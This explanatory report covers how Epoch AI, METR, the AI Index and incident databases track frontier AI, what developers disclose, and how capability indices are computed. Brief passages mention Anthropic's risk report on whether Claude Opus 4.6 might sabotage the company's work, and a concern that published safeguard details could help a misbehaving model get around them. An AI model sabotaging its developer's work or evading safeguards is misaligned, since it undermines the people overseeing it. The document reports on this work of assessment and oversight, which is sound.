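# Who tracks the state of the art in AI, and what the public can see

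## What there is to track, and who can see it

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, largely in private. Various outside bodies try to work out how far the companies have got, but nobody has or publishes a complete picture. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, keeps databases of models, chips and data centres and runs its own tests, as it explains in *Making sense of AI*. Stanford University's AI Index gathers statistics on the field once a year. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests models and reviews the evidence that companies hold about them. Some governments receive reports from developers.

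AI has no *clearinghouse*, a body that routinely receives information from many developers, checks it and passes it on in comparable form. The main obstacle is where the research happens. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that most of it goes on inside the leading companies, so outside observers and policymakers struggle to judge its pace.

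### How a frontier model comes about

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. General-purpose models can handle many kinds of task, from summarising a contract to writing software. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts.

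The work starts with data. Developers and hired data workers collect text, images and other material, much of it from the internet, remove duplicates and harmful content, and convert the rest into a form a model can learn from. The result is the *training corpus*. Developers measure the size of text data in *tokens*, the units a language model reads, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. The public normally gets only a vague description of the corpus, without an inventory of its contents.

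The next thing to track is computing power. The first phase of training runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Companies often don't disclose this number. Data centres are harder to hide, and Epoch AI and others use such evidence to estimate training compute.

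In this first phase, *pre-training*, a language model repeatedly tries to predict the next token in the corpus. Each time it misses, the training software adjusts the model's *parameters*, the connection strengths inside its network. This produces a base model with broad knowledge but unpolished behavior. In *post-training*, developers prepare the model for use by training it further on chosen examples and rewarding the answers they want. Outsiders usually learn little beyond the names of the techniques. Companies tend to guard their measurements of pre-training progress as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

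Testing is much more open. Developers alternate between post-training and test runs until the model meets their specifications. Many of the tests are *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. When a company releases a model, it normally publishes a selection of the scores in a system card, a document describing the model's abilities and risks. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes this as standard practice for two benchmarks relevant to automating AI research, RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro.

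Before a model's release, and sometimes instead of it, the company's staff use the model for work, which may include writing code, running experiments or producing training data for its successor. An *internal model* is one that a company has trained and may use itself but has not released. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that some such models are released later and others never are. Charnock and colleagues instead count any model used for sensitive work inside the company, even if customers can use it too. The public gets mostly fragments of information about this stage. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has mentioned that its researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex versions. Anthropic has written that its Mythos model was widely used inside the company late in the model's development.

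This stage may grow. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 participants clearly addressed whether companies would release models capable of doing AI research. Ten expected companies to keep them internal, four expected public release, and six gave more mixed answers. These are guesses about the future from a small group, but one interviewee described a specific way it could happen. A company could keep its large base model internal and sell cheaper models *distilled* from it (trained on its outputs), so customers would be testing the distilled models rather than the large one.

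Once a model is released, outsiders can test it themselves. Most companies offer access through a website or a programming interface. With an *open-weight model*, anyone can download the trained parameters, though the training data may still be secret. Testers still have to be careful about what they are testing. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models with web access and content filters, so a failure may come from a filter and a success from a search engine. Developers also keep updating their systems after release, so a result from spring may not hold in autumn.

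### Four things to follow

A tracker could follow research results, model capabilities, the inputs used to build models, or how people use them. "State of the art" ordinarily means the best result so far on a stated task or measure, but its meaning differs across these four. Much of the confusion about who is ahead comes from mixing them up.

For research results, the state of the art has a fairly clear meaning, which is the best known answer to a stated problem. A reader can check a published proof or algorithm without access to the machine that found it. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that in November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, with a Claude model that the company had not released. Someone who tracks mathematics can record that result, but someone who tracks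 models can't test the model because it is unreleased.

Capability, what a model can do across many tasks, is harder to track because a model's standing depends on what it is compared with. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that GPT-4 scored 80.9 on DROP, a test of reading comprehension and arithmetic. The best earlier general language model had scored 70.8 when shown only a few examples, and a system trained specifically for the test had scored 88.4. GPT-4 was therefore the state of the art among general models but well short of it overall. Benchmarks can also reach *saturation*, when the leading models all score so high that the test no longer separates them. And the abilities of current models are uneven enough ("jagged" in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*) that the best model for one job can be a poor choice for another.

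Measured by inputs, the state of the art is the largest training run or the biggest data centre. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) takes this approach, defining a frontier model as one that ranked in the top ten by training compute when it came out. That definition is narrower than "most capable". Since early 2025, capability gains have increasingly come from post-training and from giving models more computing power while they answer, so a model with a modest training run can outperform one trained with more compute.

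Unlike the others, use has no obvious "best". The nearest equivalent is probably the most demanding work that anyone trusts a model to do without supervision. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers report whether their internal models typically run unsteered for seconds, minutes, hours or days, and what share of the changes to their training software a human expert reviews. These numbers would be very useful, but no public leaderboard can supply them, because they describe how a company works and can't be learned from a copy of the model.

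### Three levels of visibility

Each fact about a frontier model has one of three levels of access: published to all, shared with selected outsiders under conditions, or known only inside the company. Different facts about the same model can have different levels.

GPT-4's score of 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, is an example of the first level. OpenAI published the score, so anyone could read it, and anyone with access to the model could ask it the same questions and compare the results.

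Newcomers tend not to know about the middle level. In early 2026 Anthropic prepared a report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. The public version has *redactions*, places where Anthropic removed confidential material before publication. METR (2026) received the unredacted version and other materials, and published a review that assesses Anthropic's case and discusses the redactions. METR acted as a *third-party evaluator*, an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its evidence.

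This arrangement gives the public a judgement by someone who has seen the evidence. The value of that judgement depends on how much of the evidence the evaluator may repeat. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that when METR studied the pace of Anthropic's research later in the year, Anthropic cut most of the evidence METR had found most useful, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

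Outsiders can give only imperfect examples of the third level, because they can name something only after part of it has got out. The same METR study provides a small one. It covers three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026, under the names Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic gave METR those names, and METR understands that the company uses different ones internally. The models' existence is now public, and METR received some of their test scores under conditions, but their internal names have stayed inside the company.

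Catalogues can track very little at this level. Epoch AI's database holds more than two thousand models, and its rules, set out in *Inclusion*, require reliable documentation that a model exists before it is added. The requirement is sensible, but it excludes any model that is successfully kept secret. Governments are not much better placed. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that regulators cannot reliably find out for themselves which internal systems exist, what they can do or how companies use them.

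Charnock and colleagues want far more disclosure, but they don't think everything should move up to the first level, and they take the companies' worries seriously. News of a big training run could tip off competitors long before release. If one company revealed that it had shifted much of its computing power to internal research, its rivals might feel pushed to do the same. Details of safeguards could help people, or a misbehaving model, get around them. Charnock and colleagues propose publishing summaries and sending the sensitive parts to auditors and regulators through secure channels. This is a reasonable compromise, but it relies mostly on the middle level, where the public has to trust someone else's account.

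### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

Published papers used to include much of what now sits at the lower levels. The change is clearest when we compare what OpenAI disclosed about GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) with what it disclosed about GPT-4 in its 2023 technical report.

| | GPT-3, from Brown and colleagues | GPT-4, from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 175 billion parameters | No figure |
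| Text seen in training | 300 billion tokens | No figure |
| Training compute | 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, with the working | No figure |
| Hardware | V100 chips on a Microsoft cluster | No information |
| Data | Five named datasets and the share of each | "Publicly available" data and licensed data |
| Test results | More than two dozen datasets | More than 30 exams, plus standard benchmarks |

The earlier paper was not fully open, since it identifies two of its five datasets, both collections of books, only as "Books1" and "Books2". But outsiders could still use it to catch other people's mistakes. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) gives GPT-3's training data as 570 gigabytes of text. In the original paper, 570 gigabytes is the size of one component, the filtered web pages, which made up 60% of the training mix. The error is minor, but a reader can find it in a few minutes because Brown and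 colleagues published the breakdown. Nobody outside OpenAI could use the GPT-4 technical report to check a figure for that model in the same way.

OpenAI declined to give further details of GPT-4's architecture, size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Its report includes a chart showing that OpenAI could accurately predict GPT-4's final pre-training performance from much smaller models, some trained with less than a ten-thousandth of the compute. But the chart shows compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers can't tell from it how large the training run was.

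Of the four things a tracker might follow, capability stayed public but inputs became secret. OpenAI did promise to share more technical details with additional third parties, who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. This would, in effect, move the inputs to the middle level.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much OpenAI's silence was due to safety and how much to commercial interests, since a company with purely commercial motives could also cite safety. The safety reason may still be true. In November 2026, McCandlish gave similar reasons for Anthropic's redactions, saying that the material was commercially sensitive and that publishing it might show others how to go faster. Not every developer followed OpenAI's lead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes some as highly transparent, but finds that the public and policymakers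 know little about how most advanced models are developed.

One recent move the other way was *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), in which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's internal record of pre-training progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, and lower is better. On a logarithmic scale, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A more recent model, at about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki accepts that the figures give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but argues that the need for shared safety measures outweighs this. He wants other companies to publish their own figures as a basis for common limits on development.

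The numbers are not yet a good measure of the whole field. Companies train and test on different data, and perplexity doesn't capture the large gains from letting a model reason at length before it answers. Everyone can now read the scores, but the test text is OpenAI's internal code, so nobody outside the company can rerun the test.

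## Public catalogues of models, papers and incidents

People who want to look up an AI model, a record score or an accident usually start with a public catalogue. Epoch AI keeps the largest one for models. Between 2018 and 2025, researchers looked up the best published results on the site Papers with Code. The AI Incident Database and a monitor at the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, cover accidents and misuse. The contents of these catalogues depend on who collects the entries, what rules they follow and who pays them.

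### One record in Epoch AI's database

Llama 2-70B is an open-weight language model that Meta released in July 2023. Epoch AI's *Records*, a guide to the fields in its model database, uses it as the worked example because it is unusually well documented, and most records contain less detail.

Epoch AI runs an automated Google search every week to find new models for its database, and its staff add others from the news, conference proceedings and the bibliographies of important papers. According to *AI Models*, the database's public front page, major models should generally appear within two weeks of release, but less prominent ones can take months.

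To be included, a model must also be reliably documented, have a component that learns, and have actually been trained. Epoch AI gives two early examples. The Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, one of the first neural learning systems, is included even though it has no paper of its own, but a theoretical study of similar systems is excluded because nobody trained a model for it.

Models in the database can also earn the label "notable". Any one of these is enough:

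- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater
- more than a million monthly users
- state-of-the-art performance, normally on a recognised benchmark
- historical significance
- a decision by Epoch's staff that the model matters as much as the others

Llama 2-70B qualifies as notable on citations (16,911), use, cost and historical significance. Its estimated cost of $1.1 million is just above the threshold. State-of-the-art performance is not among its listed grounds, so a model can be notable without being the best.

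Epoch AI's current documentation gives the citation threshold as 5,000, but the front page still gives 1,000, as did the older *Epoch Database Guide*, and the *Changelog* has no entry for the change. The discrepancy doesn't affect Llama 2-70B, but it determines whether a paper with 2,000 citations that meets no other notability criterion appears in statistics about notable models.

The "frontier" label has a similar problem because the field guide reserves it for models in the top five by training compute at release, while the front page and the Epoch AI overview use the top ten. Epoch labels 1,128 models notable but only 138 frontier, and the guide shows no frontier label for Llama 2-70B.

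The rest of the record has about thirty fields. According to the record, Llama 2-70B has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 1,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 1,728 hours, or 72 days. A notes field shows how Epoch estimated the training compute. A calculation based on the chips gave about 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP, and one based on the size of the model and its data gave about 8.4 × 10²³. The guide prints the final figure as "8.1e+0", which is missing part of its exponent, but readers can work out from the notes that it should be 8.1 × 10²³.

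Nearly every record in Epoch AI's database has a name, a date and an organisation, but only 64% have a parameter count, 38% have training compute and 15% have a training time. Epoch also grades its figures by confidence. According to its *Estimation*, a "confident" entry should be within a factor of three of the truth and a "speculative" one within a factor of about thirty. Epoch rates its figure for GPT-4's compute as speculative because it relied on second-hand reports about the hardware and training time.

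Records often change after they are first added. Epoch AI's *Database updates* explains that staff often add a compute estimate later and that software refreshes most citation counts each month, so an old model can become notable without anyone editing its record. Readers can report mistakes by email. The database has grown from 3,545 models on 13 June 2026 to 3,731, though the overview still gives "over two thousand". Coverage is best for language and vision models since 2018 and weaker for fields such as audio generation.

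That imbalance may grow, because Epoch plans to prioritise the very frontier in 2026 and give less attention to everything else (*2025 impact report*, 2026). This is a reasonable choice for an organisation that had 21 full-time staff and spent $5 million in 2025, but it matters to people who use the database to study the whole field.

Epoch AI depends heavily on Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy. Epoch's *Our funding* lists its larger donations, and about 95% of that money came from Coefficient. Coefficient's main grant of October 2026 was $22.7 million, more than four times Epoch's total spending in 2025. Epoch also does paid work for companies it tracks, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and holds some AI and semiconductor shares. It publishes these interests and seeks full editorial control over any work it releases.

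The arrangement has caused problems at least once. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics benchmark, and was the only AI company with access to it. In *What is Epoch*, Epoch admits that it made a mistake in how it disclosed the funding and that OpenAI's special access reduced confidence in the results of OpenAI's models. This is probably less of a problem for the model database, since outsiders can often check its entries against published sources.

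### Papers with Code

Epoch's front page lists Papers with Code among the sources for its database. Papers with Code launched in 2018 to link machine-learning papers to their software, and it also ranked their results. Each leaderboard covered one combination of task, dataset and metric. For example, a leaderboard might cover object detection on COCO, a large collection of labelled photographs, scored by mean average precision, which measures how accurately a system finds and labels the objects. The best published score came first, with a link to the paper and usually to the code.

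People did much of this work by hand. An annotator opened a paper, found a number in a results table and labelled it with its task, dataset and metric. *AxCell* (2020) was an attempt to automate the job. On one set of test papers, only 27% of the results the software extracted had the correct task, dataset, metric and score, compared with 7% for the previous system.

Papers with Code joined Facebook AI in December 2019. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible with the Support of the Community* (López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca, 2026) says the move came with assurances that the site would remain "neutral, open and free". Meta, Facebook's parent company, shut it down in July 2025. The old address now leads to a list of trending papers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, according to *Papers With Code alternative* (2026), a page by CodeSOTA,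 one of the sites competing to replace Papers with Code.

López-Moreno and colleagues list the historical results tables and the links to independent code among the losses that are not fully recoverable. They may be a little too pessimistic about the tables, since Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive* holds a collection of them, along with about 300,000 records linking papers to code. But an archive can't take in new results, and Papers with Code had also hosted people's data. In *Missing dataset after PapersWithCode migration*, a thread on a Hugging Face forum, a researcher called Arnaud asks whether to upload some missing datasets again. The only other user to reply couldn't explain the situation either.

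Volunteers had built much of the registry but had no say in whether it stayed online. Many had entered results from other people's papers, so the researchers who wrote them had no particular reason to keep copies. Once Meta lost interest, no other organisation had a duty to maintain the registry. López-Moreno and colleagues want journals and conference proceedings to store records of verified code with the articles, so that the records at least wouldn't all depend on one organisation.

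Hugging Face offered to continue the work of Papers with Code on its own platform. Papers with Code accepted published results from anywhere, but Hugging Face requires the model itself to be on its platform and to work with its testing tools. This excludes closed models, and therefore most frontier models.

In May 2026 Niels Rogge, an engineer on Hugging Face's open-source team, relaunched Papers with Code at a new address. He uses AI agents to read papers and build the leaderboards, and at launch he was checking the results himself. A week later, he wrote in *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (2026) that the site had about 3,000 results. Users can submit a paper, a blog post or a code repository, and AI fills in the tasks, methods and scores. Accepting blog posts and repositories matters for tracking frontier models, which companies often announce without an academic paper. The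 new site still relies on one company, and initially relied on one engineer.

AI has become much better at reading results tables since 2020. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, built a similar catalogue for machine learning on data in the form of networks, such as molecules. In a trial on one large table, all six language models copied the numbers without error and differed only over which rows to include, which can confuse people too.

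With this method Ritzert extracted 27,723 results from 885 papers. In 67.1% of the papers, at least one result was significantly worse than a score that another paper had already reported for the same method. A new method can then look like an advance because it is compared with an outdated score. The problem was less common for OGB, a group of benchmarks whose organisers maintain a leaderboard by hand. Ritzert takes this as a sign that a central place to look up scores helps.

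It probably does, but the evidence is fairly weak. The rate was also lower for another, relatively recent set of benchmarks, so age may be part of the explanation. Where neither paper gave a margin of error, Ritzert counted any difference as significant, which raises the 67.1% figure.

### Two annual reports and their sources

Many readers see this data second-hand, in a yearly report. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), came out in April. Its data came from Epoch, GitHub, LinkedIn, McKinsey and three other organisations. The steering committee includes Jack Clark of Anthropic and James Manyika of Google, and Business Data Solutions' summary of the report lists Google, OpenAI and Open Philanthropy among the supporting partners. The AI Index describes itself as independent, but it gets support from two of the companies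 whose models it counts and shares a funder with Epoch.

The chapter *Research and Development* (2026) takes its figures on models from a copy of Epoch's database dated 12 February 2026, so by December they were almost ten months old. It warns that Epoch's selection is "not a census". It counts 95 notable models for 2025, 87 of them from industry, and reports a decline from 2024, for which one of its charts shows 98. The gap of three is too small to mean much, because papers from late 2025 had had little time to collect citations by February and Epoch keeps adding older models that it missed.

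Small errors appear where the front of the report repeats figures from the chapter. The chapter states that industry produced over 90% of "notable AI models", but the list of top takeaways at the front calls them "notable frontier models", which in Epoch's terms is a far smaller group. The chapter also compares the water that GPT-4o uses in a year with the drinking water needs of 12 million people, while the front of the report gives the number as 1.2 million.

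*The State of AI Report*, published every October, is a more personal project led by Nathan Benaich, who has invested in AI companies since 2013. His firm, Air Street Capital, advertised for a researcher to work on the 2026 edition for about 30 days at up to $3,000, with duties including fact-checking and coordinating peer review. The report is more current than the AI Index. Its 8 October edition includes figures from August, and Benaich was still revising it at the last minute. He also grades his predictions from previous years.

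The summary of findings in *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) relies less on Epoch than on other trackers and on the AI companies themselves. Its rankings come from Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, and Arena, where users vote for the answers they prefer. Anthropic led one ranking and Google led the other. For AI's role in building AI, the summary uses Anthropic's own index, which outsiders can't recalculate. By that index, Claude led 26% of the company's measured research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

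Conflicts of interest are now easier to spot. *The Year AI Went Industrial*, an article about the 2025 edition, noted that Benaich acknowledged conflicts without specifying them. In the 2026 summary, he argues that robotics is close to a breakthrough and, in the same paragraph, names four companies he has invested in.

The AI Index copies its counts of notable models from Epoch AI, so the two will always give similar counts. A reader who checks one of these reports against other publications may therefore mistake a single source for several. The AI Index has also paid Epoch for research, and Epoch mentions citations by the AI Index when it introduces itself. None of this makes the numbers wrong, but a mistake in Epoch's database would appear in both places.

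### Counting incidents

Several published counts of AI accidents and misuse also come, directly or indirectly, from one source, the AI Incident Database. The public submits cases, and editors decide what counts as an incident. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), another chapter of the AI Index, reports 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. AI News and Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* give the same numbers. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) takes its data from the database by way of an earlier AI Index, and notes that totals for past years keep changing as people add old cases.

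The OECD's monitor is a second source, and it lists far more. It had 435 entries for January 2026 alone, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. Most of the gap comes from the OECD's method. It takes articles from Event Registry, a news service, and uses AI to summarise them. It also includes hazards, meaning situations that could lead to harm but haven't yet. By early December 2026 the monitor listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards.

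Individual entries show how broad this is. One from 2 December covers a lawsuit in which Icecat, a Dutch data company, accuses OpenAI of training ChatGPT on its product database without permission and demands €155 million. The court hasn't ruled on the claim. Another entry from the OECD covers a Nigerian police official's general warning that AI-generated fake news could threaten national security, rather than any particular piece of fake news.

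Both catalogues rely largely on the press, so their counts depend on journalists as well as on events. Roughly:

recorded incidents = events × share that the press reports × share that the catalogue picks up

The 55% rise in the AI Incident Database's count between 2024 and 2025 could come from more harm, more press coverage, more diligent submitters or a mixture. Suppose 1,000 harmful events happen every year and the press reports 20% of them. A catalogue that includes every report will record 200. If interest in AI grows and the press starts reporting 30%, the catalogue will record 300, although the amount of harm is the same. More harm is quite likely part of the database's rise, given how many more people and companies now use AI, but we can't tell from the count how large a part.

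The count can also be too low, because it leaves out accidents that companies handle quietly and harms whose victims don't know that AI was involved. The OECD allows for this in *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), which sorts the reports into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and examines which are taking up a growing or shrinking share of media coverage. Press data can show those changes well, but it gives at best a rough indication of how often AI causes harm.

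### Research that companies hold back

Catalogues of papers and models also miss work that a company publishes late or not at all. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal review of papers and now held strategically important papers on generative AI for six months before publication. The change was notable because DeepMind's parent, Google, had published the 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

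A delay like this distorts the record even when the paper eventually comes out. Epoch dates a model by its publication, announcement or release, because outsiders rarely know when the work was finished. A result held back for six months will appear six months late in any trend that uses those dates. If some companies delay their papers and others don't, those that publish promptly will seem further ahead than they are.

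Outsiders can't count the papers that companies leave unpublished, but they can see how much is missing from the work that is released. According to Stanford HAI, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code and made the code fully open for four. In 2020, about as many models had fully open training code as had none. Academic researchers may also be sharing less code. *Position: Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (2026) examined accepted papers at five leading conferences and found that the share with public code fell at all five in 2025, after several years of increases. At two of them, the decline had started in 2023.

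Epoch and Google DeepMind jointly published a method for putting scores from different tests on one scale, which became the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In a testimonial for Epoch's impact report, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind writes that the company also uses the method on its internal models. Outsiders can apply the method to any model with public scores, but they don't have the results for those internal models.

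Missing data can create a false trend. In the AI Index, the largest reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, but over the same period OpenAI, Anthropic and Google stopped publishing the figure for several of their largest models. The AI Index says that the reported counts probably understate the real growth, and estimates of training compute have continued to rise.

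## How capability scores from different tests are combined

Most comparisons of frontier models rely on benchmarks, which Epoch AI estimates tend to saturate within one to three years. Researchers then move to harder tests, whose scores aren't comparable with the old ones. Developers also use different benchmarks for different models, so two models may have no test in common.

In Epoch's 2025 data, LLaMA-65B, which Meta released in early 2023, scored 54% on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 25% on Epoch's much harder FrontierMath. We can't tell from these two scores alone how far apart the models are, but GPT-4 connects them because it shares a test with each. It scored 92% on GSM8K and 1% on a mock version of a competition for strong secondary-school students, on which GPT-5 scored 87%.

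Epoch uses chains like this to put models on one scale. METR measures tasks by how long they take people, Artificial Analysis averages scores from tests it runs itself, and Arena relies on users' votes.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI launched its Capabilities Index, or ECI, in October 2025, and it now combines 41 benchmarks. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central formula:

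expected score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, the number that Epoch publishes. D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. The slope, α, sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is 50%.

Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 0.1 and a difficulty of 160 (both values are invented).

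| Capability (C) | α(C − D) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 169 | 0.9 | 71% |
| 174 | 1.4 | 80% |
| 190 | 3.0 | 95% |
| 200 | 4.0 | 98% |

The first two models differ by five points in capability and nine percentage points on the test. The last two differ by ten points in capability but only about three percentage points on the test.

This matters because Epoch estimates capability from scores. On this benchmark, a score of 74% implies a capability of 170.5 and a score of 76% implies 171.5. Near the top, 96% implies 191.8 and 98% implies 198.9. A two-point error, perhaps from a few badly worded questions, therefore moves the estimate by about one point at the lower scores and about seven at the higher ones. Epoch's method partly offsets this by assuming that scores vary less as they approach 0% or 100%, but in this example the estimate for the model at 200 would still be more than three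 times as uncertain as the estimate for the model at 169.

The formula would need an infinite capability to produce a perfect score, so Epoch treats 100% as 99.9%. On the invented benchmark, that implies a capability of 229, while a limit of 99% would imply 206. The effect on the real index is much smaller because each model has scores from several benchmarks. It may still matter, as Tim H (2026) argued in November in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*.

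Slopes differ a lot between real benchmarks. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. A model needs to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, and about 13 on ARC-AGI. So ARC-AGI separates models of similar ability better, but over a narrower range of ability.

Epoch's software estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope together, choosing the values that best reproduce the recorded scores. If strong models do badly on a benchmark, its estimated difficulty rises, and so does the estimated capability of any model that does well on it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks by finding the single set of values with the smallest errors. In November 2026,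 Epoch changed the software to produce a range of plausible values for each model, as *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains. Epoch publishes the average of that range, together with an interval that should contain the true value 90% of the time if the statistical model's assumptions hold.

Test scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves each C − D unchanged, and so every prediction. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties and halving the slopes also leaves the predictions unchanged. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those two scores therefore have no uncertainty, and any other model's score and interval describe its position relative to them.

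The estimates are least reliable at the frontier, where people care about them most. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because these have few good scores. Epoch now requires each model to have at least four scores between 10% and 90%, after adjusting for the range of each test. This sensibly excludes models with too little information, but it would also exclude a model that scored 95% on everything, so the index needs a steady supply of harder tests.

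Epoch's newsletter of 11 November 2026 gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 17 November Epoch reported that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with Fable 5.2. Five points is a large gap. When the index launched, it corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. Differences of a fraction of a point can be misleading. In the 2025 data, GPT-5 scored 150 at its medium setting and 149.63 at its high setting, even though the high setting did better on both FrontierMath and the mock competition. A model's score can also change when its own results haven't, because Epoch refits everything when new data comes in.

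### METR's time horizons

METR introduced its alternative, the *50% time horizon*, in March 2025. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which METR expects a model to succeed half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates a model's time horizon. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whose results a computer can check. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to rely on expert estimates instead. It then runs the AI model six times on each task and fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as the human time rises. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. Epoch uses the same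 kind of S-shaped curve, but infers the difficulty of a test from other models' scores rather than from human times.

GPT-5's time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model worked. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. GPT-5's reliability also varied between tasks of similar length. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest, so the time horizon doesn't mean that it could do every two-hour task half the time.

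The horizon also depends heavily on the required success rate. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success and only 27 minutes at 80% when METR first tested it, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The 80% figure is more relevant to anyone who wants to hand over work without checking it, though it still allows one failure in five.

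Time horizons have no maximum, but the tasks used to measure them limit how long a horizon can be measured reliably. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a January expansion from 170 tasks to 228, which raised the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The larger set was soon inadequate. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) discusses the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which had an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. When a model completes most of the longest tasks, there are few failures from which to estimate the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

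METR then built a harder set of tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate that would multiply them by about ten in a year.

The full title of that report adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Cost is one reason. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* gives the example of 50 new tasks that each take a person 32 hours. Having two people attempt each task would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars, before paying anyone to design the tasks. By the time the work is done, a newly released model may be able to complete most of them.

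The other difficulty is that much research work has no answer that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November tests included some tasks of this kind. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results are hard to place on a scale of hours, because a person could spend a week designing an evaluation and still produce a bad one.

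*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis, allowing for errors in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR tended to give harder tasks to stronger people, a possibility that remains untested.

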